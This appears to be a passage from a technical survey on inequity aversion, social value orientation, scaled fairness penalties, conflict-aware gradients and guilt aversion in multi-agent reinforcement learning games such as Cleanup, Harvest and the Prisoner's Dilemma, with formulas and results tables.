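Wei and colleagues tested the method mainly with pairs of agents. In Cleanup, they made cleaning harder by making the beam fail half the time, and they trained each kind of agent ten times. The inequity-averse agents in the comparison lose reward when they earn more or less than their partner.

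| Agents in Cleanup | Reward per step | Equality of rewards | Equality of cleaning | Runs in which both cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic and fairness preference | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2 of 10 |

Pairs with a shared reward cleaned almost as much as the new agents, but one agent did all the cleaning, and each unit of cleaning produced less food. Inequity-averse agents got fairly equal rewards, mainly because the agent that didn't clean left some apples for the one that did. With a beam that always worked, both new agents cleaned in six of ten runs, while both inequity-averse agents cleaned in three.

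Wei and colleagues did not train agents with a social value orientation for comparison, but their runs at ρ = 1 come close. At that value their function takes the linear form, and its weight of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 67°. When they held the weight fixed and lowered ρ from 1 to −0.2, total cleaning hardly changed, but both the rewards and the cleaning became more evenly divided. The agents seem to have cleaned because of their concern for each other, and to have divided the cleaning more evenly because of their preference for equality. When they gave very little weight to their own returns, equality in both rewards and cleaning fell sharply.

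In Harvest, the new agents also collected the most, at 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for agents with a shared reward, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity-averse agents. However, each figure comes from a single training run. Agents in the same group earned nearly equal rewards under every method, so a preference for equality had little to correct. In groups of five, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference, and even at ρ = −10 the agents still overharvested somewhat.

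## Inequity aversion: disliking being behind and being ahead

The inequity-averse agents in Wei and colleagues' comparison derive from an older model in economics. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, wanted a single utility function to explain why people turn down unfair offers at a cost to themselves and yet behave selfishly in competitive markets. Under their function, a player gains nothing from another's success as such. What matters is whether the other player is ahead or behind, and by how much:

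U_i = R_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ_j max(R_j − R_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ_j max(R_i − R_j, 0)

Both sums run over the other N − 1 players. The weight α scales the penalty for earning less than others (disadvantageous inequity aversion), and β scales the penalty for earning more (advantageous inequity aversion). Economists loosely call these two aversions envy and guilt. Inequality among the other players isn't penalized.

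Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1, and no larger than α. A player who is ahead and has β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1 the player would throw a dollar away just to narrow the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind will give up a dollar if doing so costs the other player at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is 2 dollars at α = 1 and 1.25 at α = 4.

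### The human experiments

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive offer. Fehr and Schmidt collected studies covering 875 offers. Of these, 71 per cent gave the responder between 40 and 50 per cent of the money, and fewer than 4 per cent gave less than 20 per cent. Responders often rejected low offers. The pattern held in Indonesia with stakes worth three months' income.

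Aversion to being behind explains the rejections. If the responder's share *s* is below one half, accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s) and rejecting is worth 0, so the responder rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is a third of the money when α = 1. Even a selfish proposer who expects such responders will make a decent offer.

Competition among proposers changes the result. In another experiment, nine proposers made offers to one responder, who could accept only the best offer. The responder was getting practically everything within five or six rounds in each of four countries. The model predicts this for any α and β. No single proposer can prevent an unequal outcome, because somebody else will make the deal, so each is better off trying to win it.

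Public goods games were the hardest case. Each player decides how much of an endowment to contribute, and every dollar contributed pays *a* dollars to everyone in the group. Because *a* is less than 1, contributing loses the giver money even though it benefits the group. Across a dozen sets of experiments, 73 per cent of 1,042 people contributed nothing in the final round. Yet when Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players pay to reduce each other's earnings, about 80 per cent contributed everything in the final round. The same people had mostly free-ridden without that option.

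In the model, a player whose fellow players all contribute will join them only if β is greater than 1 − *a*, and one or two free-riders are usually enough to stop the others from contributing. When players can punish each other, a single player can get the whole group to contribute. If there are four players, *a* is 0.4 and a punishment costs a fifth of the damage it does, that player must only have α above 1.5 and β of at least 0.6 to make a credible threat to punish free-riders. The selfish players then contribute to avoid punishment.

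To test the model across games, Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of weights that fitted the ultimatum results and applied it to public goods games with four players. They put 40 per cent of people at β = 0.6 and the rest at 0.25 or 0. With these weights, the model predicts that about 3 per cent of randomly formed groups could sustain contributions without punishment and 61 per cent could with it. The test was roughly successful, but it assumes that people with a high α also have a high β, and that groups settle on the best of many equilibria, including one in which nobody contributes.

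The model fits some other findings badly. In the dictator game, where one player decides how much to give away, it predicts that people will give either nothing or half, but in one study about 60 per cent gave something in between. People also accept lower offers when a random device generates them than when a person chooses them. Because the model depends only on outcomes, it can't distinguish bad luck from bad treatment, and the learning agents described below have the same limitation.

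### The two small games

With the material payoffs used throughout, the row player's effective payoffs are:

| Row player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate | 3 | −5α |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: defect | 5 − 5β | 1 |
| Stag Hunt: hunt stag | 40 | −30α |
| Stag Hunt: hunt hare | 30 − 30β | 20 |

When β is above 0.4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting on a cooperator is worth less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium for any α and β, because cooperating with a defector is worth at most 0 and defecting is worth 1. This makes the game a Stag Hunt. A large social weight removes both greed and fear from this game, whereas inequity aversion removes only the greed and can increase the fear.

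In the Stag Hunt, both equilibria remain whatever the weights. When both players hunt hare, they end up equal, so neither incurs a penalty, and hunting stag alone is even worse than it was without the penalty.

The two weights also have opposite effects during learning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with β above 0.4, cooperating is the better choice if the partner's probability of cooperating exceeds (1 + 5α)/(5α + 5β − 1). With β = 0.6 and α = 0, this threshold is 1/2, and raising α to 0.6 raises it to 4/5. In the Stag Hunt, the threshold is (2 + 3α)/(3 + 3α + 3β), which is 2/3 when both weights are zero. Raising β to 0.6 lowers it to 0.42, and raising α to 0.6 as well brings it back up to 0.58.

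Two learners that start by acting at random therefore move towards cooperation only if β exceeds α by more than 0.6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or by more than 1/3 in the Stag Hunt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead (α ≥ β), which rules out both conditions. Learners with such human-like weights would tend to move towards defection even where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

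Taking turns to move helps players cooperate. If the second player sees the first player's move and has β above 0.4, it copies that move. A selfish first player then does better to cooperate, getting 3 points instead of 1. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than people who chose simultaneously.

### Comparing rewards over time

*Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), an early version of the paper introduced above, adapted the function to games played over many steps. Agents rarely get their rewards at the same moment, so applying the function to the rewards at each step can't distinguish two agents taking turns from one agent taking everything. If two agents alternate, each eating an apple on every other step, then at any given step one gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0. The gap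 is just as large if one agent eats an apple at every step and the other never eats.

Their solution was to compare smoothed rewards. Each agent *j* has a running total that fades a little at every step and rises with each new reward:

e_j(t) = γλ · e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t)

γ is the usual discount factor, and λ, another number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly past rewards fade. If γλ were 0.95, for example, an apple would lose half its weight in about 14 steps. The smoothed rewards of the two agents taking turns would always differ by about 0.5, while the agent that took everything would have a lead that levelled off at 20.

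The full subjective reward, from which the agent learns in place of its material payoff, is

u_i(t) = r_i(t) − α/(N − 1) · Σ_j max(e_j(t) − e_i(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ_j max(e_i(t) − e_j(t), 0)

This corrects an error in the printed formula. In both versions of the paper, the last sum has e_j where the agent's own e_i belongs, so the comparison meant to detect when the agent is ahead leaves out its own history. In the early version, Hughes and colleagues also multiplied each smoothed reward by the current step's reward, which would make every comparison zero whenever nobody was eating. They later dropped this multiplication. An appendix swaps the two letters, using α for being ahead and β for being behind.

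The agents need more information than selfish learners do, since each one observes the smoothed rewards of all the others at every step.

Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. This β is much smaller than the threshold of 0.4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the two numbers aren't comparable because the penalty here accumulates over time. When an agent that is already ahead of everyone eats another apple, its lead grows by 1, and it is penalized for that increase at every later step until the lead fades. Leaving discounting aside, the penalties add up to β/(1 − γλ). With β = 0.05 and γλ = 0.95, they total 1, which equals the reward for the apple. Somewhat stronger aversion could make eating a net loss for any agent in the lead.

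### Two steady cleaners, one policeman

The main experiments put five agents in Cleanup or Harvest for episodes of 1,000 steps. Agents could use the beam to fine each other 50 points, and the user lost 1 point only if the beam hit. Hughes and colleagues tested the two aversions separately and compared agents that had each one with selfish agents that used the same learning algorithm.

In Cleanup, when all five agents in a group were averse to being ahead, two of them steadily cleaned large amounts of waste, and the collective return was far higher than that of selfish groups. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to a clear signal. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty most quickly by cleaning, because this grows apples for the others to eat. The work was still divided unequally, with two agents doing the cleaning permanently, because agents with no aversion to being behind are not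 penalized for cleaning while others eat.

Aversion to being ahead also suits the payoffs of Cleanup. Hughes and colleagues measured the game with trained agents and found greed, which β also acts on in the small games. People who played Cleanup in the experiments of *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) faced the same incentives.

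The remedy worked only when a large share of the group had the aversion. A reviewer objected that the aversion leaves an agent very exploitable, and Hughes and colleagues concede this in the published paper. Aversion to being behind did not help in Cleanup. Fines may push an agent to try something new, but they don't make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, by contrast, aversion to being behind helped much more than aversion to being ahead. Five agents averse to being ahead did only slightly better than selfish ones. Harvest requires agents to hold back, but whether an agent is ahead depends heavily on which apples are nearby, so the penalty for being ahead is an unreliable signal of when to hold back. Aversion to being behind worked even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined the others when they overharvested, which kept the apples from running out.

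The formula shows why the agent issued fines. With five agents and α = 5, each point of a rival's lead lowers the agent's reward by 1.25 per step. When the agent fines a rival, it loses 1 point and wipes out the rival's lead, but it also falls a point further behind every other agent that is level or ahead. Over a single step, fining raises the agent's reward if the rival's lead is above 0.8, plus 1 for each of those other agents. A selfish agent would lose the point and gain nothing at that step.

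Fehr and Schmidt's analysis of public goods games also found that one enforcer can be enough. The enforcer must lose less than α/((N − 1)(1 + α)) points for each point of damage it does. In Harvest it loses only 0.02, so in a one-off game with five players and fines of any size, an α of about 0.09 would make the threat credible.

But the threat of punishment is much more wasteful among learning agents. Fehr and Schmidt's players foresee the punishment, so in equilibrium nobody has to carry it out, whereas learning agents discover it by being fined. Each fine destroys 51 points, the value of 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues call the resulting cooperation grossly inefficient. The groups ate far more apples than selfish groups but lost much of the benefit to fines.

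Human groups face a similar tradeoff. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) found that punishment consistently raised people's contributions, but had mixed effects on their earnings once the costs of punishing were included.

### Buttons for giving and taking

Hughes and colleagues also checked whether their agents behaved like people in dictator games. They put two agents in separate rooms, where the only way to affect each other was to press a button:

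- In Dictate apples, one agent started with all the apples and could send those it had not yet eaten to the other room.
- In Give apples, one agent started with twice as many as the other and could add apples to the other room at no cost to its own supply.
- In Take apples, the agent with fewer apples could remove all of the other's uneaten ones, without getting any of them.

Selfish agents did not press any of these buttons, since they had no reason to. Agents averse to being ahead pressed significantly more often in the first two games, even in Dictate apples, where pressing could only reduce their own material payoff. Agents averse to being behind destroyed the richer agent's apples in the third game. These results follow almost directly from the reward function, so they mainly confirm that the agents learned what it implies. They also show that an agent can satisfy an aversion to inequality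 by making another agent worse off.

### The argument from short-term payoffs

Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion should help in intertemporal dilemmas generally. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Over a short enough horizon, defecting earns more than cooperating. This is part of the definition of an intertemporal dilemma.
2. A defector therefore soon pulls ahead of the cooperators.
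3. If the defector is averse to being ahead, it incurs a penalty straight away, which reduces what it gains by defecting.
4. If the cooperators are averse to being behind, they incur a penalty at the same moment and fine the defector, which also reduces its gain.
5. An agent has to discover how to defect by exploring and will do it badly at first. A cooperator will therefore not switch if the remaining gain is smaller than the cost of learning.

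The direct penalty in step 3 is weaker in an intertemporal dilemma than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting on a cooperator earns 2 extra points and immediately takes 3 from the partner. This opens a gap of 5, so a β of 2/5 is enough to cancel the gain. In an intertemporal dilemma the harm to others comes later, so in the short run the gap is only about as large as the gain, *g*. The penalty is then at most β*g*, which outweighs the gain only if β is above 1, a value Fehr and Schmidt considered implausible.

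The argument can still hold for two reasons. First, smoothed rewards let a lead accumulate, so even a β of 0.05 can cancel the gain if γλ is above 0.95. Second, if step 5 is right, the penalty doesn't have to cancel the whole gain. But step 5 can only preserve cooperation that already exists, so it doesn't help at the start of Cleanup, when the river is dirty and no agents are cleaning it.

Let F_D and F_C be the fines that a defector and a cooperator can each expect over the short horizon. Defecting is no longer worthwhile when F_D − F_C is greater than *g*, the gain from defecting. Fines that fall equally on both don't deter defection, however large they are. But since each fine takes 50 points, a gain of one apple disappears if a defector's chance of being fined is just 2 percentage points higher than a cooperator's. So punishment can deter defection without falling mainly on defectors,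 although poor aim makes it more wasteful and harder to learn from.

### Whom the fines hit

In a one-off public goods game, the formula predicts that contributors will punish the free-rider and not each other. Contributors all earn the same, so none of them can reduce their inequity penalty by punishing another, but the free-rider earns more than they do. Fehr and Schmidt contrast this with a rival model in which people compare themselves with the group's average. A contributor in that model is below the average and can close the gap equally well by punishing anyone, including another contributor. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, cooperators did most of the punishing, and most of it was aimed at defectors.

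In Harvest, being ahead is a less reliable sign that an agent has defected. It may be ahead because it is stripping a patch bare or because it is carefully harvesting a rich one. The formula gives other agents an equal incentive to target it in either case.

The aversion that motivates agents to police each other could also motivate them to retaliate. Suppose all five agents have α = 5 and start with equal points, and one of them then loses 50 points to a fine. It is now about 50 points behind each of the others. By fining any of them, whatever that agent has done, it can cut its penalty at the next step by about 60 while giving up less than 5. If only one agent in the group is averse, the others don't have this motive to fine it back. Measuring how often fines hit cooperators requires a record of who fined whom, because collective return doesn't show it.

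One reviewer asked for something similar, the earnings of each type of agent in mixed groups. These figures would show whether the lone enforcer in Harvest gained materially from keeping order or gave up earnings for everyone else's benefit.

### Delaying the penalty

Evidence from both games supports the early-warning account of credit assignment. Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty for being ahead in Cleanup and the penalty for being behind in Harvest, and neither penalty helped once it was delayed. In Harvest, agents learned to police effectively only when the enforcer received the penalty at the same time as the overharvesting that caused it.

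A short delay hardly changes the total penalty over an episode, so it should have little effect on which policies are best for an agent with perfect foresight. But it breaks the connection between the penalty and the action that caused it, which a learner depends on. The result doesn't show that good timing is sufficient, though, because a late penalty can also wrongly discourage whatever the agent happens to be doing when it arrives.

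### Later tests

Before the authors replied, another reviewer of the 2018 paper doubted that the results would extend beyond selected games and settings. Later work partly supports this doubt. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, inequity-averse pairs rarely shared the cleaning, and their returns varied greatly between runs. Agents of every kind fined each other at random at first in Cleanup but quickly learned to stop, so lasting punishment played no part in that game.

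In the single Harvest run, the inequity-averse pair improved rapidly, peaked, and then declined as the agents learned to strip the map. This is not a strict replication, because Wei and colleagues used two agents instead of five, gave both the same preferences, and used a different version of the learning algorithm. But a remedy that depends on one agent policing four others may not help much when there are only two agents.

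The comparison also depends on accurate information. Mohamed and colleagues tested agents that saw only part of the map and had to estimate how others were doing. In Cleanup, agents without memory earned nothing because they misjudged the others' prospects and reacted to gaps that didn't exist. Strong aversion could also stop agents from harvesting even when they knew the true rewards.

Aiming for equal rewards also makes sense only if the agents have equal opportunities. Demir and colleagues dropped this assumption by making apples worth more to some agents than to others.

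## Fairness between agents with unequal rewards

Inequity aversion treats a gap between two agents' rewards as a sign that one of them has taken too much. If one agent gets less for the same behaviour, a gap exists even when both cooperate. Demir and colleagues illustrate the problem with two prisoners, the second of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The table shows the years they serve, with the first prisoner's sentence first.

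| Years in prison | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 1, 6 | 3, 5 |
| First defects | 0, 8 | 2, 7 |

Each prisoner serves a year less by defecting, whatever the other does, so this is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the sentences no longer show who defected. If only the second prisoner defects, the defector serves five years and the cooperator three, so a simple comparison of their sentences makes the defector look like the injured party.

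### How a dislike of inequality backfires

Each prisoner's reward is minus the years served, less the Fehr–Schmidt penalties for inequality. The second prisoner always serves longer than the first, so of the two penalty weights only α, the weight on being behind, affects its choice. If the first prisoner cooperates, defecting cuts the second's sentence by 1 year and the gap between them from 5 years to 2, which raises its reward by 1 + 3α. If the first defects, the gap falls from 8 years to 5 and the gain is the same. A stronger dislike of being behind therefore increases what the second prisoner gains by defecting and harming the first.

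The first prisoner is always ahead, so only β matters, and defecting is worth 1 − 3β more than cooperating. If β is above 1/3, the first prisoner cooperates even with a defector. In the only equilibrium, the first prisoner cooperates and the second defects. The first then serves three years instead of the two it would have served by defecting as well, so the social term has made it exploitable. Without the extra five years, the same weights would have made mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

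People also tend to cooperate less when payoffs are unequal, according to the experiments that Demir and colleagues review. Several found that disadvantaged players defected more often, but one found that players with high rewards were less cooperative.

### Scaling, weighting and local comparison

Demir and colleagues make three changes, which they apply both to inequity aversion and to the target form of social value orientation. They begin by replacing each agent's smoothed reward with its position in that agent's own range:

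ê_i = (e_i − e_i^min) / (e_i^max − e_i^min)

Here e_i^min and e_i^max are the lowest and highest smoothed rewards the agent has had so far. If each prisoner's range runs from their longest sentence to their shortest, each scores 0.67 when both cooperate and 0.33 when both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 1 and the cooperator scores 0.

The scaled values enter only the social term, and the agent receives its ordinary material payoff. Mutual cooperation carries no penalty, while defecting on a cooperator reduces the defector's reward by β. Since three years count as one unit, β must exceed 1, rather than 1/3, to remove the temptation to defect. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Scaling therefore gives the unequal prisoners the same Stag Hunt that inequity aversion creates between equal ones, including the fear that the other will defect.

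Scaling also removes an ambiguity in the angle used for social value orientation. An agent with a smoothed reward of 2 whose partner has −1 gets an angle of about −27°, and so does an agent with −2 whose partner has 1. Scaled rewards are never negative, so this can't happen.

The second change multiplies α and β, or the strength of the angle penalty, by a number φ for each type of agent. Demir and colleagues argue that agents whose actions have larger effects should meet a higher standard, but the values they chose don't always fit this argument. In their Coin Game, the low-reward agent could make its partner lose 3 points by taking a coin, while the high-reward agent could make its partner lose only 1. Yet under inequity aversion, Demir and colleagues set φ to 4 for the low-reward agent and 12 for the high-reward one, so the larger weight went to the agent with higher rewards, not the one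 that could do more damage. In some games it isn't clear who has the advantage. In one that Gary Charness and colleagues used, the second player earns more than the first when both cooperate (13 against 10) but less when both defect (6 against 7).

The third change reduces the information each agent needs. An agent observes the scaled rewards of only the agents it can see. To estimate the scaled reward of an agent out of sight, it copies the most recent estimate held by any agent in view. Agents must still share their rewards, but only with those nearby.

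### Results in the Coin Game and Harvest

In the unequal Coin Game, one agent gained 0.5 points for each coin it took and lost 1 point when its partner took one of its coins. The other agent gained 1.5 and lost 3. Selfish learners took every coin, as in the ordinary game. Inequity aversion produced some cooperation, though less from the high-reward agent, and social value orientation helped only a little. With the three changes, inequity-averse agents of both types learned to collect only their own coins, and learned faster.

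The Harvest experiments had ten agents, five earning 0.5 per apple and five earning 1.5, and used the original game's removal beam. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving and left the apples to the others. The penalty for being behind may explain this. With α = 3, each apple eaten by a high-reward agent that was already ahead immediately took 0.5 points from every low-reward agent, as much as a low-reward agent earned by eating an apple. By the time the lead from that apple faded, the penalty totaled about 4.6 points.

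The low-reward agents probably stood still because they failed to learn. Their penalties depended mostly on what other agents did, which would have hidden the effects of their own actions. Standing still wasn't a best response to these penalties, since eating an apple would have narrowed the gap in rewards.

Under social value orientation with a 45° target, low-reward and high-reward agents hit others about equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of play. Demir and colleagues conclude that low-reward agents were targeting them to reduce the gap in rewards. That is plausible, but the totals don't show who hit whom, and some of the hits may have come from other high-reward agents. With the three changes, the difference in time out of play disappeared and the apples lasted longer.

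Unequal abilities also caused problems. When five of the ten agents had a wider beam, inequity aversion raised returns compared with selfish learning but widened the gap between the two types of agent, which the revised version closed.

Demir and colleagues ran each condition ten times, but they published the results as learning curves and tested the three changes only together, so the results cannot show how much of the improvement came from scaling. They also chose φ separately for each game and type of agent, which gave the revised methods extra settings to tune.

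### What an observed range leaves out

The scaling formula uses only the rewards an agent has experienced, although Demir and colleagues describe scaling as an adjustment for the agent's potential. If one agent steadily earns 1 point per step and another earns 0.1, their smoothed rewards level off at about 9.2 and 0.92 with the decay used in these experiments. Each is at the top of its own range, so both agents score 1. The poorer agent gets this score whether it is incapable of earning more or the richer one has always kept it away from the apples.

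Past defection distorts the comparison in another way. Suppose the first prisoner has always cooperated, and so has only served sentences of one or three years, while the second has experienced all four outcomes. When both cooperate, the first is at the top of its observed range and scores 1, but the second scores 0.67. The second prisoner counts as behind because its range includes the shorter sentence it got by defecting.

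Something similar happened in a Coin Game where, after one agent took its partner's coin, only coins of that agent's colour appeared for 25 steps. That agent had the wider observed range, and Demir and colleagues attribute this to its defection provoking its partner to defect. When the coins simply had different values, the ranges settled quickly and reflected the difference in reward, as intended.

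Even a perfectly known range depends on outcomes that nobody would choose. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes this weakness in welfare measures that scale everyone's utility from 0 to 1. If the prisoners had a further option that gave the first three years and the second twenty, both would prefer mutual cooperation to it. But the option would widen the second prisoner's range to 5 to 20 years, which would raise that prisoner's score for mutual cooperation from 0.67 to 0.93. The first prisoner's score would stay at 0.67, so the measure would now treat an equal outcome as unequal. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends equalising the variance of people's utilities instead of their range, though the variance also depends on which outcomes one includes.

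### Which standard of fairness?

Applied to the two prisoners, the main standards disagree about which outcome is best:

| Standard | Outcome it favours | Years served |
|---|---|---|
| Most equal returns | Second defects on first | 3, 5 |
| Best return for the worse off | Second defects on first | 3, 5 |
| Equal shares of one's own range, as high as possible | Both cooperate | 1, 6 |
| Largest total | Both cooperate | 1, 6 |

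The choice depends partly on where the extra five years came from. There is little reason to make the first prisoner compensate for them if they are a deserved penalty for an earlier crime, but a fair arrangement should correct for them if a biased court imposed them. Scaling treats both cases alike because it takes each agent's range as given.

This example tests the formula's subtraction of a baseline but not its division by the range. The second prisoner's disadvantage is a constant, so subtracting a baseline from each payoff would be enough to remove it. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) suggests comparing gains instead of levels when people start from very different positions. Here, mutual cooperation saves each prisoner exactly one year compared with mutual defection.

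The unequal Coin Game does need the division, and the standards conflict more sharply there. If one coin of each colour appears per round on average and both agents collect only their own, they earn 1.5 and 0.5 per round. To equalise returns, the low-reward agent would have to take a fifth of the other's coins, which would leave each with 0.6. It would gain 0.1, while its partner would lose 0.9. The low-reward agent can't earn more than this without its partner earning less than it does. Requiring each agent to earn the same share of its own reward range would leave the 3-to-1 split unchanged.

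*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the arguments for scaling. Without it, maximising the total favours whoever has the largest numbers, and helping the worst off favours whoever has the smallest. Scaling gives everyone an equal say and stops people from gaining influence by exaggerating. These arguments are persuasive if reward numbers are arbitrary units chosen by a designer, but weaker if the numbers measure something comparable, such as food or money, because then the low-reward agent really is poorer.

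Nash welfare is based on the product of the agents' returns. Doubling one agent's rewards doubles the product for every outcome, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same and Nash welfare can be used without knowing the agents' reward ranges. But it requires positive returns and a sensible zero point. In the Coin Game example, it favours the 1.5 and 0.5 split.

In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) trained seven agents in Cleanup to maximise the sum of the logarithms of their returns, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the product of the returns. The group ate about 120 apples per episode, split fairly evenly. Agents trained on the plain total of their returns ate about 40, nearly all of which went to two agents, with a Gini coefficient near 0.8. The plain total should also favour 120 apples over 40, so these agents did poorly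 because they failed to learn, rather than because the objective favours that outcome. Xu and colleagues attribute this failure to what is in effect the lazy-agent problem.

### Changing the update instead of the reward

Fairness does not require a social term in the agents' rewards. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026), a principal that set the other agents' payments learned a contract that equalised those agents' outcomes without reducing efficiency. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) changes how each agent learns and leaves payments unchanged.

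A learning algorithm improves a policy by moving its parameters along a gradient, the direction in which some objective rises fastest. In Kim and Sycara's method, each agent computes one gradient for its own return and another for the group's average return, which means that the agents must share their rewards. The update then works as follows:

1. If the two gradients don't conflict, the agent follows a weighted sum of them.
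2. If they conflict, the agent checks which is lower, its own expected return or the group's average.
3. It follows the gradient for the lower one, after removing the part that would reduce the higher one.

For example, if an agent that is worse off than average has gradient (1, −1) and the group's gradient is (0, 1), the agent moves along (1, 0). That raises its own return and, for a small enough step, leaves the group's average unchanged.

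In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, however, this procedure never changes an agent's policy. The policy is just a probability of cooperating, and lowering it always raises the agent's own return but lowers the average. The two gradients therefore point in exactly opposite directions, so removing the harmful part leaves a gradient of zero. Two agents that start by choosing at random continue to do so, and an agent that starts by cooperating keeps cooperating with a defector.

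Kim and Sycara's proof that every agent's return converges to the group average assumes that the trimmed gradient never vanishes and that conflicts keep recurring as long as a gap remains. They acknowledge that the second assumption may not hold in practice. The two unequal prisoners could never reach equality anyway, because the second always serves at least two years more than the first.

Agents have more options in larger games. In Unfair Coins, 15 of every 16 coins are green on average, so a green agent and a red agent that each collect their own colour get very unequal returns. The red agent can equalise returns with the smallest loss in total return by taking about 23 per cent of the green coins, which cuts the total by 44 per cent. In Cleanup and Harvest, Kim and Sycara placed two of the four agents nearer the apples. The table gives the Gini coefficients, where lower values mean more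 equal returns.

| Training method | Unfair Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own return | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Group average | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Weighted sum of gradients | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| Conflict-aware gradients | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

When agents in Cleanup were trained on the group's average reward, one monopolised the apples while another mostly cleaned. With conflict-aware gradients, the group earned about as much, and all four agents got fairly similar returns. Inequity-averse agents failed to learn Cleanup. In Harvest, their returns were slightly more equal than with conflict-aware gradients, but much lower.

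These averages come from only four runs per method. In Unfair Coins and Cleanup, training on the plain weighted sum produced most of the gain in equality over training on the group average, so handling conflicts separately added comparatively little. It made more difference in Harvest, where training on the weighted sum led to less equal outcomes than selfish training.

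## Guilt as aversion to disappointing another agent

Inequity aversion compares what agents receive, so its penalty is the same whether the agent that fell behind was counting on a good outcome or had expected nothing. Guilt in the everyday sense often turns on that difference. Researchers who build guilt into agents have used the word for three separate things:

- a dislike of being ahead, which is advantageous inequity aversion (β)
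- a dislike of leaving another agent with less than it expected, which is guilt aversion (θ)
- a penalty that an agent imposes on itself after a wrong act, such as defecting

They can come apart even in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| What the agent does | Dislike of being ahead | Guilt aversion | Penalty for a wrong act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects on a cooperator that expected 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
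| Defects on a cooperator that expected 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Defects on a defector that expected 3 | No | Yes | Yes |

### Letting someone down

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, defined guilt aversion for games in general. One player lets another down if its choice leaves the other with a lower material payoff than the other expected before play began. If player *j* expected φ_j and receives R_j, the let-down is

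D_j = max(φ_j − R_j, 0)

Some of this may not be player *i*'s doing. Battigalli and Dufwenberg therefore subtract the smallest let-down that *i* could have brought about, given what everybody else did:

u_i = R_i − θ·(D_j − min D_j)

The minimum runs over *i*'s own possible choices, and there is one such term for each other player. The subtraction keeps *i* from being penalised for other players' behaviour. It doesn't affect which choice is best, because *i* can't change the amount subtracted.

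Player *i* can't observe φ_j. What *j* expects depends on what *j* believes *i* will do, so *i* needs a belief about *j*'s belief, which economists call a second-order belief. Guilt aversion belongs to psychological game theory, which extends ordinary game theory by allowing payoffs to depend on what the players believe as well as what they do. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2022) surveys other uses of the theory, including reciprocity and self-esteem.

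The 2007 paper also defines guilt from blame, in which a player cares how much the other thinks it meant to let them down. Suppose Ann and Bob can each steal from Cleo, who has 2 dollars and sees only that her money has gone. A lone thief gets 2 dollars and lets Cleo down by 2, so if Ann and Bob mind letting her down and θ is above 1, neither will steal if the other abstains. If they mind only the blame, θ may have to be as high as 2, because Cleo can't tell which of them stole the money.

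### Expectations in the Prisoner's Dilemma

If the partner expects 3, the row player's effective payoffs are:

| Partner expects 3 | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 − 3θ | 1 − 2θ |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator if θ is above 2/3, and against a defector if θ is above 1/2. A weight above 2/3 therefore makes cooperation best whatever the partner does. (A partner that defects could still expect 3, if it thought the row player equally likely to cooperate or defect.)

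If the partner expects only 1, defecting on a defector does not disappoint it, so defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0, however large θ is. For any expectation φ between 1 and 3, greed disappears when θ exceeds 2/φ and fear disappears when θ exceeds 1/(φ − 1). The θ needed to remove fear therefore grows without bound as φ approaches 1.

An equilibrium of such a game has to specify beliefs as well as actions. In a psychological Nash equilibrium, as Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Expectation vs. Reality*, set it out, each player's action is a best response and everyone's beliefs match what the players actually do. If both players have the same θ, the Prisoner's Dilemma has these equilibria in which each makes a definite choice:

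| What both players expect to happen | Expected payoffs | Equilibrium when |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 1, 1 | Always |
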